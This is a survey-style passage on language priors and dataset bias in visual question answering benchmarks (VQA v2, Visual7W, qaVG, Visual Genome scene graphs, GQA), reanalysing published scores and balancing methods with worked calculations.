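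In the survey *Visual Question Answering*, Wu, Teney and colleagues (2016) call pair accuracy arguably one of the most rigorous measures of scene understanding. They also report the criticism that balancing "artificially shifts the distribution away from the real world", where some answers are more common than others. This objection is stronger against balanced training than against balanced tests, because knowing which answers are common can help a program in everyday use, but a test of vision should not reward that knowledge. Some of the skew in the clipart data, such as the total absence of rain, doesn't reflect the real world anyway.

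Zhang and colleagues claimed that a model "*must* understand the image" to do well on their dataset, but high pair accuracy proves only that the model's answers depend on the image. One scene in each pair is an edited copy of the other. If the edits left recognisable traces, a model could learn to give the usual answer for original scenes and the opposite answer for edited ones. The pair accuracy of 39% shows that no model was doing this with much success, but the way the pairs were made does not rule it out.

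Zhang and colleagues suggested extending the method by asking workers to find photographs with a different answer to the same question, as Goyal and colleagues later did for VQA v2. They expected objects to be harder to recognise in photographs, but the pairs to be easier to tell apart, because two separate photographs differ in many more ways than a scene and its edited copy.

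## Complementary photographs and the making of VQA v2, 2016–2017

COCO contains so many everyday scenes that, for most questions about one photograph, it already includes a similar photograph with a different answer. Complementary pairs could therefore be made without editing any photographs. Goyal and colleagues had workers look for a matching photograph for every VQA v1 question about a photograph, including questions about colours, numbers and places, and released the old and new material together as VQA v2.

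### How workers found the second photograph

No worker could look through the whole collection for each question, so Goyal and colleagues first used software to make a shortlist. They ran every photograph through VGGNet, a neural network for classifying images, and recorded the activity in its next-to-last layer as a long list of numbers. Photographs with similar contents tend to get similar lists. The shortlist for each photograph was the 24 others with the closest lists.

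A Mechanical Turk worker then saw these 24 photographs together with the question and its original answer. The worker had to pick a photograph for which the question "makes sense" but has a different answer. A question makes sense if its premises are true of the photograph, so "What is the woman doing?" needs a photograph with a woman in it. Workers had to pass a test on this rule before taking part. If none of the 24 photographs met both conditions, they could choose "not possible".

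Finally, ten other workers answered the question about the new photograph, and their most common reply became its answer. In one pair, the answer to "Who is wearing glasses?" is "man" for one photograph and "woman" for the other. In another, the question is where a child is sitting, and the answers are "fridge" and "arms".

The table shows the number of questions in each part of VQA v1 and v2, counting a question once for each photograph it goes with. The v1 figures come from VQA's download page for version 1, and the v2 figures come from its current download page.

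| | Training | Validation | Test | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VQA v1 | 248,349 | 121,512 | 244,302 | 614,163 |
| Added | 195,408 | 92,842 | 203,491 | 491,741 |
| VQA v2 | 443,757 | 214,354 | 447,793 | 1,105,904 |

VQA v2 has about 1.1 million image-question pairs, nearly twice as many as VQA v1, but no new photographs. Goyal and colleagues also added roughly 18,000 questions to the test data to help them notice anomalous results. The VQA website lists which questions belong together, so other researchers can check whether a model answers correctly for both photographs in a pair.

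### How the answers changed

Goyal and colleagues grouped the questions by their opening words and measured the entropy of the answers in each group. The average, weighted by group size, was 56% higher in VQA v2 than in the original dataset. The split between "yes" and "no" answers became much more even. Among questions about sport, "baseball" moved slightly ahead of "tennis", the two together made up a smaller share of the answers, and answers such as "frisbee", "skiing" and "surfing" became more common.

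The pairs balance the answers to yes/no questions more thoroughly than the answers to open questions. Changing the answer to a yes/no question always produces the opposite answer, so complete pairing would make "yes" and "no" equally common. An open question has many other possible answers, and nothing in the procedure makes them equally common. In an invented example, "white" is the answer to 40 of 100 colour questions. The partners of those 40 photographs must have a different answer. If "white" is the answer for 24 of the other 60 partners, it is correct for 64 of the 200 photographs. Its share has fallen from 40% to 32%, but it may well still be the best guess.

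The scores of question-only models fit this account. On the official test of VQA v2, a question-only network scored 67.01% on yes/no questions, 31.55% on number questions and 27.37% on others. The deeper question-only network had scored over eleven points higher on yes/no questions in VQA v1, but only about three points higher on each of the other two types.

### Scores on the old and the new data

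To measure how much existing models relied on the old priors, Goyal and colleagues trained and tested them on both VQA v1 and v2. They used the three designs that Agrawal, Batra and Parikh had examined on VQA v1: the whole-image model (d-LSTM+n-I), the attention model HieCoAtt, and MCB, the winner of the 2016 VQA Challenge. The table gives accuracy in percent on the validation data. "Part of v2" is a balanced training set about as large as that of VQA v1, which separates the effect of balancing from that of more data.

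| Trained on | Tested on | Always "yes" | Question-only | Whole-image | HieCoAtt | MCB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| v1 | v1 | 27.38 | 48.21 | 54.40 | 57.09 | 60.36 |
| v1 | v2 | 24.04 | 41.40 | 47.56 | 50.31 | 54.22 |
| Part of v2 | v2 | 24.04 | 41.47 | 49.23 | 51.88 | 56.08 |
| All of v2 | v2 | 24.04 | 43.01 | 51.62 | 54.57 | 59.14 |

Every model trained on VQA v1 did worse when tested on VQA v2. The losses were largest on yes/no questions, where MCB fell from 81.20% to 70.40% and HieCoAtt from 79.99% to 67.62%. On number and "other" questions, both models lost only about three points. Goyal and colleagues concluded that the models had learned "severe language biases" from VQA v1.

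### Lost priors or harder photographs

This conclusion needs a check because the usual answers are right less often on the new test than on the old one, and the new photographs may also be harder to interpret.

There are two reasons to expect the complementary photographs to be harder. People tend to ask about something noticeable in a photograph, and the same thing may be small or half hidden in its partner. The shortlists also consist of photographs with similar VGGNet features, and the whole-image model and HieCoAtt both use those features, so they are likely to confuse the photographs. MCB, which uses features from a different and stronger network, lost slightly less (6.1 points, compared with 6.8 for each of the other two).

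The question-only model never receives a photograph, so its 6.8-point loss must come from the change in the answers rather than from harder photographs. The models that use images lost about as much, but the cause of their losses is less clear. MCB may have lost its 6.1 points entirely because the priors became less useful, or it may have relied less on priors and lost some of the points to harder photographs.

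More can be learned from the scores on the new photographs alone, which the published figures make it possible to estimate. The validation data of VQA v2 consist of the 121,512 old questions, which make up 56.7%, and 92,842 new image-question pairs, which make up 43.3%. For a model trained on VQA v1, therefore,

score on v2 = 0.567 × score on old photographs + 0.433 × score on new photographs

The score on old photographs is the model's score on VQA v1, so the equation gives the score on new ones.

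| Model trained on v1 | Old photographs | New photographs | Lead over question-only, old | Lead over question-only, new |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question-only | 48.2 | 32.5 | | |
| Whole-image | 54.4 | 38.6 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| HieCoAtt | 57.1 | 41.4 | 8.9 | 9.0 |
| MCB | 60.4 | 46.2 | 12.2 | 13.7 |

The models lost 14 to 16 points on the new photographs, much more than their overall scores suggest. If the new photographs had been much harder, images should have helped less, but the models' leads over the question-only model did not shrink.

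MCB's lead over the question-only model may make the new photographs look easier than they are, because the question-only model makes more mistakes on them and so leaves more room for improvement. The lead equals about 23% of the question-only model's errors on the old photographs and about 20% on the new ones. At the higher rate, MCB would have scored about 48% on the new photographs instead of 46%. By this rough estimate, harder photographs account for about two of the 14 points that MCB lost there, or one of the six that it lost on the whole test. Even those two points may be partly due to priors, because the answer that priors favor is often wrong for a new photograph, and weak evidence from the image may not outweigh it.

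The loss of priors is therefore probably the main cause of the drop, as Goyal and colleagues concluded, although their comparison alone doesn't prove it. A better control would use equally similar photographs for which the answer stays the same. If models also did worse on those, the cause would be the photographs themselves.

### What balanced training added

Training on balanced data helped the models that use images but did almost nothing for the question-only model. With a training set of about the same size as before, MCB gained 1.9 points on the new test and the question-only model gained 0.1. Training on all of VQA v2 added another 3.1 points for MCB and 1.5 for the question-only model.

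MCB outscored the question-only model by 12.2 points when both were trained and tested on VQA v1, and by 16.1 points when both were trained and tested on VQA v2. Of this roughly four-point increase, 0.7 points came from changing the test set, 1.8 from training on balanced data of the same size, and 1.5 from adding more training data. More than a third of the increase therefore came from additional examples, which might have helped even without complementary pairs.

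MCB's scores for the three kinds of questions show where the balance of the training data mattered.

| Trained on | Tested on | Yes/no | Number | Other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| v1 | v1 | 81.20 | 34.80 | 51.19 |
| v1 | v2 | 70.40 | 31.61 | 47.90 |
| Part of v2 | v2 | 74.89 | 34.69 | 47.43 |
| All of v2 | v2 | 77.37 | 36.66 | 51.23 |

With training set size held equal, balanced data raised MCB's score by 4.5 points on yes/no questions and 3.1 on number questions, but lowered it by half a point on other questions. HieCoAtt shows a similar pattern, with a gain of 0.2 points on other questions. Balancing may have helped less in this category because its questions were less skewed to begin with. A balanced training set also probably contains fewer different questions than an unbalanced one of the same size, since many appear twice, and variety may matter more for this category.

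Goyal and colleagues also tested HieCoAtt on complementary pairs. The model answered correctly for both photographs in 13.5% of pairs after training on VQA v1 and in 17.7% after training on VQA v2, while the share of pairs for which it gave the same answer twice fell from 59.9% to 49.4%. They took this as evidence that the model "has learned to tell the difference between two otherwise similar images". The figures support the weaker claim that the model became more responsive to the change of photograph, though its new answers were often wrong. The share of pairs with two different answers rose by 10.5 points, but the share with both answers right rose by only 4.2.

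In the 2019 journal version of the paper, Goyal and colleagues report a similar improvement for MCB on the test data. Its pair accuracy was 32.4% when trained on VQA v1 and about 11 points higher when trained on VQA v2. These figures are surprisingly far above HieCoAtt's, since the two models differ by only about five points on single questions. However, the two analyses use different data, and Goyal and colleagues don't say how many annotators had to agree with an answer for it to count as right, so it is safer to compare each model only with itself.

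*Learning to Compose Dynamic Tree Structures for Visual Contexts* (2018) avoids this ambiguity by testing models on Balanced Pairs, a subset of the validation data. This subset contains only pairs in which two different answers earn full marks, one for each photograph.

### The questions that stayed unbalanced

Workers chose "not possible" for about 135,000 questions, or 22% of VQA v1. Goyal and colleagues found two typical reasons. Some questions were about something small, which might not appear in any of the 24 candidates because photographs that look alike overall often differ in such details. Other questions made sense, but a different answer was rare, as with the colour of a banana.

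A longer shortlist would have helped with some of these questions, but it would have cost more, and COCO may have no photograph for which the answer to "is the woman flying?" is "yes". The method therefore tends to fail where a prior is strongest. When a question has the same answer in nearly every photograph, the answer is easy to guess and a complementary photograph is hard to find, so the question stays in the dataset unbalanced.

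The pairing also failed for about 9% of the questions. The most common answer was the same for both photographs, because people disagreed or because the worker had picked an unsuitable new photograph.

Hudson and Manning (2019), who present a later dataset in *GQA*, criticise VQA v2 on these grounds. They say the method does not cover 29% of questions, which matches the sum of the 22% without a partner and 9% of the remaining 78%. They also object that it leaves the answers to open questions "largely unbalanced", and that blind models still answer 67% of the yes/no questions and 27% of the open ones correctly. The question-only model's scores on open questions support them, since they fell so little. Goyal and colleagues write in the journal version that biases in the answers to whole types of questions may remain, because they balanced each question individually.

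### The highest score a question-only model could reach

Goyal and colleagues argued that a model without the image "must get one wrong" in each pair. This is true only of pairs whose answers differ, so the limit for a question-only model is above 50%, by an amount that depends on the share of failures. The table shows the breakdown for 100 questions from VQA v1, assuming that the 9% applies to questions that received a partner.

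| Outcome | Questions | Photographs to answer for | Most that a question-only model can get right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No partner | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| Partner with the same answer | 7 | 14 | 14 |
| Partner with a different answer | 71 | 142 | 71 |
| Total | 100 | 178 | 107 |

The limit is 107 out of 178, or about 60%. If u is the share of questions without a partner and s the share of partners with the same answer, the general formula is

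limit = (1 + s × (1 − u)) / (2 − u)

With perfect pairing, u and s are both 0 and the limit is 50%. If no question has a partner, as in VQA v1, u is 1 and the limit is 100%. Of the ten points by which VQA v2 misses the ideal, the questions without a partner account for about six and the partners with the same answer for about four. (If the 9% refers to all the original questions instead, the limit is 61%.)

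The calculation makes three assumptions:

- Each photograph has exactly one right answer, with no partial credit.
- No question occurs in more than one pair. In reality, people asked common questions about many photographs, and a question-only model has to give the same answer every time, which lowers the limit.
- The model somehow knows the best answer to every question, including questions that never occurred in training.

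The last two assumptions are generous, and the question-only model scores far below the limit, with 44.26% on the official test. Partial credit instead raises the score a model can get without seeing the photograph. If seven annotators say "yes" for one photograph and three for its partner, a model that answers "yes" both times gets nearly full marks for both. This may be why the question-only model scores 67.01% on yes/no questions, above the estimated limit, though these questions may also have a different share of failures from the rest. Always answering "yes" scores 61.20% on the same questions, so about six points of the question-only model's score come from reading the question.

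### Using the pairs to explain an answer

Goyal and colleagues also used the pairs to train a model to explain its answers with counter-examples. Asked the colour of a fire hydrant, such a model would answer "red" and show a similar photograph with a hydrant that isn't red. The researchers hoped that this would lead users to trust the model more and help them notice when it was about to fail.

Their network has a shared part that combines the question with a photograph, and two further parts that use the result. One gives the answer. The other receives an answer and scores each of the 24 similar photographs as a possible counter-example. For training, the photograph that the worker picked serves as the correct choice. The network learns by reducing this quantity:

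−log P(A | Q, I) + λ × sum over the other candidates of max(0, M − (S(picked) − S(candidate)))

S is the score of a photograph. The expression before the plus sign is small when the network assigns the right answer a high probability. The sum adds a penalty for every candidate whose score comes within a margin M of the score of the worker's choice, and λ sets the weight of these penalties.

The main measure is Recall@5, the share of cases in which the worker's choice is among the five highest-scoring photographs. Goyal and colleagues allowed five because several of the 24 photographs may be good counter-examples, and the worker picked only one.

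| Way of ranking the 24 photographs | Recall@5 (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Random order | 20.79 |
| Least likely to have the original answer, according to a VQA model | 21.65 |
| Most similar to the original photograph | 42.84 |
| Trained explanation model, first version of the paper | 43.39 |
| Trained explanation model, journal version | 46.70 |

In the first version, the trained model was only 0.55 points better than choosing the most similar photographs, a method that ignores both the question and the answer. The journal version reports a statistically significant lead of 3.9 points, with the model ranking the worker's choice first in 12.23% of cases, compared with 9.64% for similarity. The improvement is real but small, so similarity alone achieves most of what the model does without considering the question.

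Ranking photographs with a VQA model did hardly better than chance. Goyal and colleagues had pointed out that this method can favor poor counter-examples. "Playing tennis" is an unlikely answer to "What is the woman doing?" for a photograph with no woman in it, but that photograph makes a confusing counter-example. The result also fits the low pair accuracies, since a model that often fails to identify which photograph changes the answer will be bad at choosing one.

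A model could pick a good counter-example without having used the image to answer the question. The part that ranks photographs learns from the workers' choices, and in the experiments it received the correct answer rather than the network's own. It could therefore learn to find a hydrant of another colour even if the other part still answered "red" without using the image.

### VQA v2 as the standard test

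VQA v1 had been the usual benchmark since 2015, but *Tips and Tricks for Visual Question Answering* (2017) reports that priors and memorised answers had become so effective for scoring well on it that they made it harder to compare methods. The organisers of the VQA Challenge switched to VQA v2 at once. According to the VQA (2017) challenge page, they released the training and validation data on 9 March 2017 and the test data on 26 April, with entries due by 30 June.

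A version of MCB that Goyal and colleagues had retrained on VQA v2 scored about 62%, and the winning team scored about seven points more. The best teams answered correctly for both photographs in about half of the pairs. The ranking changed somewhat on this measure, with one team overtaking two that had higher overall scores.

Goyal and colleagues had predicted that balanced data would make it easier to tell good models from bad ones. They argued that on yes/no questions in VQA v1, all the leading models had learned the same priors and so got nearly the same scores. The table compares the gaps among the top four teams in the two challenges, in percentage points.

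| Kind of question | 2016, VQA v1 | 2017, VQA v2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes/no | 0.15 | 3.47 |
| Number | 1.51 | 3.19 |
| Other | 7.03 | 0.75 |

The prediction came true for yes/no and number questions, but four teams a year is a small sample, and other things changed besides the data. The fourth-place team in 2017, for instance, had the best score on number questions, probably because it used a separate model for them. The gap on other questions nearly disappeared, which balancing doesn't explain.

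In the journal version, Goyal and colleagues also tested whether the 2017 entries still relied on priors. When they left out all questions whose answer was the most common in training for that question type, the scores fell by 4 to 6 points. When they also left out questions with the second most common answer, the scores were 14 to 16 points lower than on the full test. They concluded that all entries were "significantly driven by priors".

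The size of these drops is misleading, however. For most types of yes/no questions, the two most common answers are "yes" and "no", so excluding both answers removes nearly all of these questions, which are the easiest for the models. MCB scored 78.82% on yes/no questions but 62.27% overall. If yes/no questions make up 38% of the test, as they did in VQA v1, removing all of them would lower MCB's score by about ten points, and removing a random half would lower it by about four. Much of the reported drop could therefore come from the changed mix of questions. Later researchers re-split VQA v2 to test reliance on priors more directly.

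Models have since improved a great deal. In *Molmo2*, Clark, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare their model with others on the VQA v2 validation data and ten other single-image tests. The table gives percentage scores for five of the models.

| Model | VQA v2 | Average of all 11 tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Molmo2-8B | 87.0 | 81.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 82.3 | 81.2 |
| GPT-5 | 79.7 | 83.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.0 | 76.3 |
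| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.1 | 86.2 |

Molmo2-8B scores higher on VQA v2 than the 83.30% that people scored on VQA v1 with the image in view, although the two datasets differ. A high score on VQA v2 no longer identifies the most capable model, since Gemini 3 Pro has the best average of the five models but the lowest VQA v2 score. This may be partly because the exact-match rule favours models that have learned to answer in the annotators' style.

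*DatBench* (2026), a collection of cleaned-up tests by the company DatologyAI, lists VQA v2 as a "legacy baseline" and reports that models can answer over 70% of its questions without the image. This is consistent with the limit of about 60% for a single model, because DatologyAI tried 27 models and counted a question as answerable if at least one got it right. If one model answers "yes" and another "no" to the same question, it counts as answerable for both photographs in a pair, though neither model could be right about both.

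## Regularities in Visual Genome and attempts to balance it, 2016–2020

Complementary pairs require people to find or make a second picture for every question. Researchers working with Visual Genome tried less laborious corrections that a program could apply to existing annotations. They replaced the wrong options in multiple-choice tests, changed how they scored and produced scene graphs, and discarded questions whose answers were too common.

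### Choosing an option without the question or the image

Visual7W has 139,868 questions about 47,300 photographs. Each question has one correct answer and three decoys. People wrote the decoys after reading the question and the correct answer, but without seeing the photograph.

Jabri, Joulin and van der Maaten (2016), in *Revisiting Visual Question Answering Baselines*, trained a small network that receives one option at a time, estimates whether it is correct, and then picks the option with the highest estimate. The network learned from decoys as well as correct answers, whereas most earlier systems learned only to predict the correct answer. Chao and colleagues repeated the experiment and also tested people on 1,000 of the questions. The table gives accuracy in percent, where guessing scores 25%.

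| Input besides the options | Network of 2016 | Repeated experiment | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 52.9 | 52.9 | |
| Question | 58.5 | 58.2 | 36.4 |
| Image | 63.8 | 62.4 | 75.3 |
| Question and image | 67.1 | 65.7 | 88.4 |

An earlier network that used both the question and the image had scored 52.1%, slightly less than this network scored with neither. The best previous system had scored 62.2%, less than this network scored without the question. Jabri and colleagues concluded that the systems of the time were "not significantly better" than ones designed to exploit dataset biases. In their own results, adding the image to the question and options still raised the score by almost nine points. On questions about colours and shapes, it raised the score only from about 52% to 57%.

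As on VQA v1, people who had the question but no image scored far below the network, so common sense can't explain its score. When Jabri and colleagues trained the network on VQA v1 instead of Visual7W and tested it on Visual7W, its score with the image and options fell from 63.8% to 29.4%, close to chance. Much of what it learned from Visual7W evidently applied only to that dataset, although VQA v1 has different decoys and the network may also have learned patterns from it that did not transfer.

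### How the options reveal the answer

Chao and colleagues traced the problem to how often each answer appears as a decoy. The 69,817 training questions have 19,503 different correct answers, so each is correct about 3.6 times on average. If the decoys came from the same pool, each correct answer would appear as a decoy about 10.7 times. The actual average is 7.2, so correct answers fill only about two thirds of the decoy places, and the rest contain wordings that are never correct in the training data.

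A program can exploit this by counting. If an option was correct T times in training and a decoy D times, and each question has K decoys, then

score = T / (T + D / K)

An option that never appeared in training gets 0.5. Dividing D by K (3 here) adjusts for the larger number of decoys, so an option that appears as a decoy exactly three times as often as it appears as the correct answer also gets 0.5. The table shows the calculation for an invented question about a vehicle.

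| Option | Times correct | Times a decoy | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A train | 6 | 6 | 6 / (6 + 2) = 0.75 |
| A bus | 2 | 12 | 2 / (2 + 4) = 0.33 |
| A trolley | 0 | 3 | 0 / (0 + 1) = 0 |
| A tractor | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The program picks "a train" without using the question. With the average counts from Visual7W, a correct answer gets 3.6 / (3.6 + 2.4) = 0.6, while a wording that has appeared only as a decoy gets 0. This rule alone scores 48.73% on the test questions, which accounts for about 24 of the 28 points by which the options-only network beats chance.

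The decoys have another weakness, because their writers never saw the photographs. For "What animal is running?", they might offer "tiger", "lion" and "cat" alongside the correct answer, "dog". All four fit the question, but a program that detects a dog in the photograph can choose correctly without reading the question. This explains why people scored 75.3% when given only the image and the options.

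### Decoys from similar questions and from the same photograph

Chao and colleagues concluded that a good set of decoys must meet three conditions. Each answer should appear as a decoy roughly in proportion to how often it is correct for other questions. Some decoys should be plausible to anyone who has only the question, and some to anyone who has only the image. A single decoy can rarely do both, since an answer that fits both the question and the image is usually correct.

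They therefore wrote a program that makes two kinds of decoys, both from answers that are correct for other questions:

- For question-based decoys, it represents each question as the average of its word vectors, which are lists of numbers that tend to be similar for words with similar uses. It then takes the answers to the most similar questions in the dataset.
- For image-based decoys, it takes the answers to other questions about the same photograph, in random order.

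The program discards any decoy that contains the correct answer or forms part of it, such as "daytime" for "during the daytime". It also discards decoys too close in meaning to the correct answer, as measured with WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy of concepts. It keeps three decoys of each kind, so each question has seven options and random guessing is right 14.3% of the time.

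The table shows accuracy on Visual7W in percent. The networks trained and were tested on the same kind of decoys each time.

| Input besides the options | Original decoys | Image-based | Question-based | Both kinds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 52.9 | 27.0 | 34.1 | 17.7 |
| Question | 58.2 | 84.1 | 40.7 | 37.8 |
| Image | 62.4 | 27.3 | 55.0 | 23.6 |
| Question and image | 65.7 | 84.1 | 57.6 | 52.0 |
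| People, question and image | 88.4 | | | 84.1 |
| Guessing | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 14.3 |

The test needs both kinds of decoy. With only image-based decoys, the network scores 84.1% whether or not it has the image, because the answers to other questions seldom fit the one being asked. With only question-based decoys, it scores 55.0% without the question. With both kinds, adding the image to the question and options raises the score by 14.2 points, compared with 7.5 points on the original test. Adding the question to the image and options raises it by 28.4 points, compared with 3.3 on the original.

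Even if each answer appeared equally often as the correct answer and as a decoy, a network could still use the question to guess without seeing the image. Chao and colleagues tested this by adding six random answers to the original options, choosing common answers more often. A network given only the options then scored 11.6%, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten. A network given the options and the question still scored 50.3%, compared with 31.9% when the six added decoys came from their own procedure.

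The new decoys probably made some questions ambiguous. "Lady" and "woman" have a lower WordNet similarity score (0.632) than "cat" and "dog" (0.857), so the program can keep a synonym of the correct answer as a decoy. But people's accuracy fell by only 4.3 points, and some of that drop may be due to having seven options instead of four.

Researchers still test what models can do with only part of the input. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), which presents a Polish test for vision-language models, runs the models once without the image and once without the question.

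### What a question-only score of 43.9% means

Visual Genome's own questions came without decoys. Chao and colleagues used their procedure to turn them into qaVG, a multiple-choice dataset with more than a million questions. The scores follow the same pattern as on Visual7W.

| Input besides the options | Image-based | Question-based | Both kinds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 29.1 | 36.2 | 19.5 |
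| Question | 89.3 | 45.6 | 43.9 |
| Image | 29.5 | 60.2 | 25.2 |
| Question and image | 89.2 | 64.3 | 58.5 |
| People, question and image | | | 82.5 |
| Guessing | 25.0 | 25.0 | 14.3 |

A network without the image scores 43.9% on the finished test, where guessing among the seven options would score 14.3%. A better baseline for a network that can read the question is about 25%, because it can rule out most image-based decoys, leaving roughly four plausible options. The network scores 89.3% when all the decoys are image-based, and adding these decoys to the question-based ones lowers its score by only 1.7 points.

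The other 19 points show that some of the plausible options are still more likely than others. Part of the reason is that a very common answer can't appear as a decoy often enough. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that "white" is the answer to 40 of 100 similar questions with three question-based decoys each. For "white" to be no better a guess than other options, it would have to appear as a decoy 120 times. Yet it can appear at most once in each of the 60 questions where it is wrong. In general, if an answer is correct for a share p of the similar questions and each has K decoys, it can be neutral only if

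K × p ≤ 1 − p, which means p ≤ 1 / (K + 1)

With three decoys, the limit is 25%. Any answer more common than this remains a good guess, however carefully the program chooses the decoys.

The score of 43.9% therefore measures the remaining language prior, not how often the full network ignores the image. Adding the image raises the score by 14.6 points, and people score another 24 points higher, so models have considerable room to improve by using the image better.

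### Predicting relations from the names of objects

Visual Genome is also the main dataset for scene graph generation, in which a program finds the objects in a photograph and predicts the relations between them. The names of two objects can suggest their relation before the program examines how they appear together, just as a question can suggest its answer before a program examines the image. For a man and a shirt, for example, "wearing" is a good guess.

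In *Neural Motifs*, Zellers, Yatskar and colleagues (2017) tested such guesses on the commonly used version of Visual Genome, which keeps 150 kinds of objects and 50 kinds of relations. A program that always guesses the most common relation between two kinds of objects is right 70% of the time, and 97% of the time if it is allowed five guesses. About 91% of relations concern position, such as "behind", or possession, such as "has", and only 8.7% describe activities such as eating or carrying.

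These regularities led them to test a simple frequency table, which records how often each relation occurred in training between two objects with the given names. A second version covers only pairs of objects whose boxes overlap, since nearly all annotated relations are between such objects.

Zellers and colleagues compared the table with neural networks using recall@K, the share of a photograph's annotated relations that appear among a program's K most confident predictions. The measure doesn't penalise extra relations, because the annotations are incomplete. The results table gives recall@50 in percent. Message passing is an earlier network, which they improved by giving it their own object detector, and MotifNet is their new network.

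| Method | Names and boxes given | Boxes given | Nothing given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Message passing | 59.3 | 34.6 | 20.7 |
| Frequency table | 59.9 | 32.4 | 23.5 |
| Frequency table, overlapping boxes | 60.6 | 32.3 | 26.2 |
| MotifNet | 65.2 | 35.8 | 27.2 |

When the object names and boxes are given, the frequency table doesn't use the photograph at all, yet the version for overlapping boxes achieves 93% of MotifNet's recall. In the other two settings, it needs a detector to name the objects but still uses no visual information about the relation between them.

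MotifNet also builds in the statistics of object names by adding a learned bias for each pair of names to its scores. The visual features do help somewhat. Averaged over the three settings and two values of K, the better frequency table scores 40.7%, MotifNet without information about the surrounding objects scores 42.4%, and the full network scores 43.6%.

### Mean recall and its weaknesses

A program can get high recall by predicting common relations and never predicting rare ones. Two papers, *Knowledge-Embedded Routing Network for Scene Graph Generation* (2019) and *Learning to Compose Dynamic Tree Structures for Visual Contexts*, therefore proposed mean recall, which computes recall separately for each kind of relation and averages the results. Suppose a test contains 90 cases of "on" and 10 of "parked on". A program that always predicts "on" has a recall of 90% but a mean recall of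 50%.

Mean recall changed the ranking of the methods. With object names and boxes given and K = 100, MotifNet has higher ordinary recall than the plain frequency table (67.1% versus 64.1%) but lower mean recall (15.3% versus 16.0%), so its advantage came from common relations.

In the same comparison, a table of object names has higher mean recall than a network with visual features, so high mean recall is not evidence that a program looks at the image. Mean recall tests whether a program handles rare relations, and a program can raise its score by predicting them more often. *Iterative Scene Graph Generation* (2022) notes that even a single design can trade ordinary recall for mean recall, and that researchers seldom report this trade-off. It proposes using the harmonic mean of the two measures, which is low if either is low. *Leveraging Predicate and Triplet Learning for Scene Graph Generation*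 (2024) notes that methods with quite different strengths can still get the same combined score.

### A counterfactual correction

Tang, Niu and colleagues (2020), in *Unbiased Scene Graph Generation from Biased Training*, tried to separate useful context from harmful bias. They gave three reasons why some relations dominate: people carry bags more often than dogs do, annotators find "beside" easier to label than a specific activity, and annotators prefer "person on bike" to "person riding bike". The first helps a program rule out absurd relations, while the other two bias it towards vague ones.

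Their method leaves training unchanged and asks at test time what the network would have predicted without seeing the two objects. The network first scores the relations as usual. It then scores them again with the visual features of both objects replaced by averages from the training data, while the object names and the features of the surrounding region stay the same. The final score is the difference:

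corrected score = score with real features − score with average features

Suppose a photograph shows a dog standing on a surfboard, and the network scores "on" at 5 and "standing on" at 3 (the numbers here are invented). With average features, the scores are 4.5 and 1. Subtracting these gives corrected scores of 0.5 for "on" and 2 for "standing on", so the network now chooses the more specific relation. Most of the support for "on" came from the context, while the dog's appearance supported "standing on".

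Tang and colleagues compared this with two standard remedies for rare categories, giving them more weight in training or showing them to the network more often. The results below are for MotifNet. The first two columns give percentages for K = 100 with names and boxes given. "Unseen combinations" are relations between particular kinds of objects that never occurred in training. The last column gives the rank of the correct photograph when a program uses generated scene graphs to search 1,000 candidates for the one that matches a set of captions, and a lower rank is better.

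| Method | Mean recall | Recall on unseen combinations | Median rank of the right photograph |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 15.8 | 14.5 | 155 |
| More weight for rare relations | 21.9 | 0.9 | 159 |
| Rare relations shown more often | 20.0 | 14.3 | 124 |
| Counterfactual correction | 29.1 | 18.2 | 91 |

Recall on unseen combinations is the more convincing evidence, because a program can't get these relations right by looking up how often they occurred between the same objects. Giving rare relations more weight raised mean recall but almost eliminated correct predictions for unseen combinations. The correction improved both measures, and the better retrieval suggests that its scene graphs also described the photographs more distinctively.

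Ordinary recall fell, and Tang and colleagues found that the lost predictions were mostly common relations such as "on", which the corrected network had replaced with more specific ones such as "standing on". Recall counts a true but more specific answer as wrong if the annotator wrote "on", so the size of the drop is weak evidence about whether the scene graphs became less accurate.

### Noise in the scene graph labels

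Later researchers found problems in the annotations that better scoring can't solve. *REACT* (2024) lists interchangeable labels in the most commonly used version of Visual Genome, including the objects "plane" and "airplane" and the relations "wears" and "wearing". Mean recall counts "wears" and "wearing" as separate relations, so it partly rewards a program for guessing which word the annotator used.

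Correct labels can also be uninformative. *Fine-Grained is Too Coarse* (2023) shows that models trained on this version tend to describe a plane by its wing and tail, without mentioning how it relates to the sky around it. Models trained on a version with more informative relations included such connections. *DeiSAM* (2024) reports missing and incorrect objects in the scene graphs, which led to wrong targets in a dataset built from them. *Run Like a Girl! Sports-Related Gender Bias in Language and Vision* (2023) found that women are underrepresented among the people labelled in Visual Genome, so when a person is hard to make out, a male label is more likely to be correct.

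### How GQA generates and balances questions

Hudson and Manning used a program to generate GQA's questions from Visual Genome's scene graphs. Because they knew the structure of every question, they could control the answers much more closely than they could have with questions written by hand.

They first cleaned the scene graphs by merging synonyms, correcting typing errors and removing implausible relations. They ran object detectors to check that an object was unique or absent before asking a question that depended on this. Their program then filled in 524 sentence patterns, of which 274 came from VQA v1. It could replace a name such as "the apple" with a description such as "the apple to the left of the white refrigerator", so that answering took several steps. For questions with the answer "no", it chose an object or attribute that was false but plausible in the scene.

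The program produced 22,669,678 questions about 113,018 images and recorded the steps needed to answer each question. For "What color is the apple on the white table?", the steps are to find the white table, find the apple on it and report the apple's colour.

The steps allowed Hudson and Manning to sort the questions into groups at two levels. A broad group contains, for example, all questions about colour, and a narrow group all questions about the colour of apples. They balanced the broad groups first and then the narrow ones:

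1. The program counts the answers in a group and ranks them from most to least common.
2. It takes the most common answer as the "head" and all the others as the "tail". If the head is more than b times as large as the tail, it randomly discards questions from the head until the ratio is b.
3. It adds the next answer to the head and repeats the comparison, continuing down the ranking.
4. Throughout, it keeps the ratio between neighbouring answers within fixed limits, so that the ranking stays the same.

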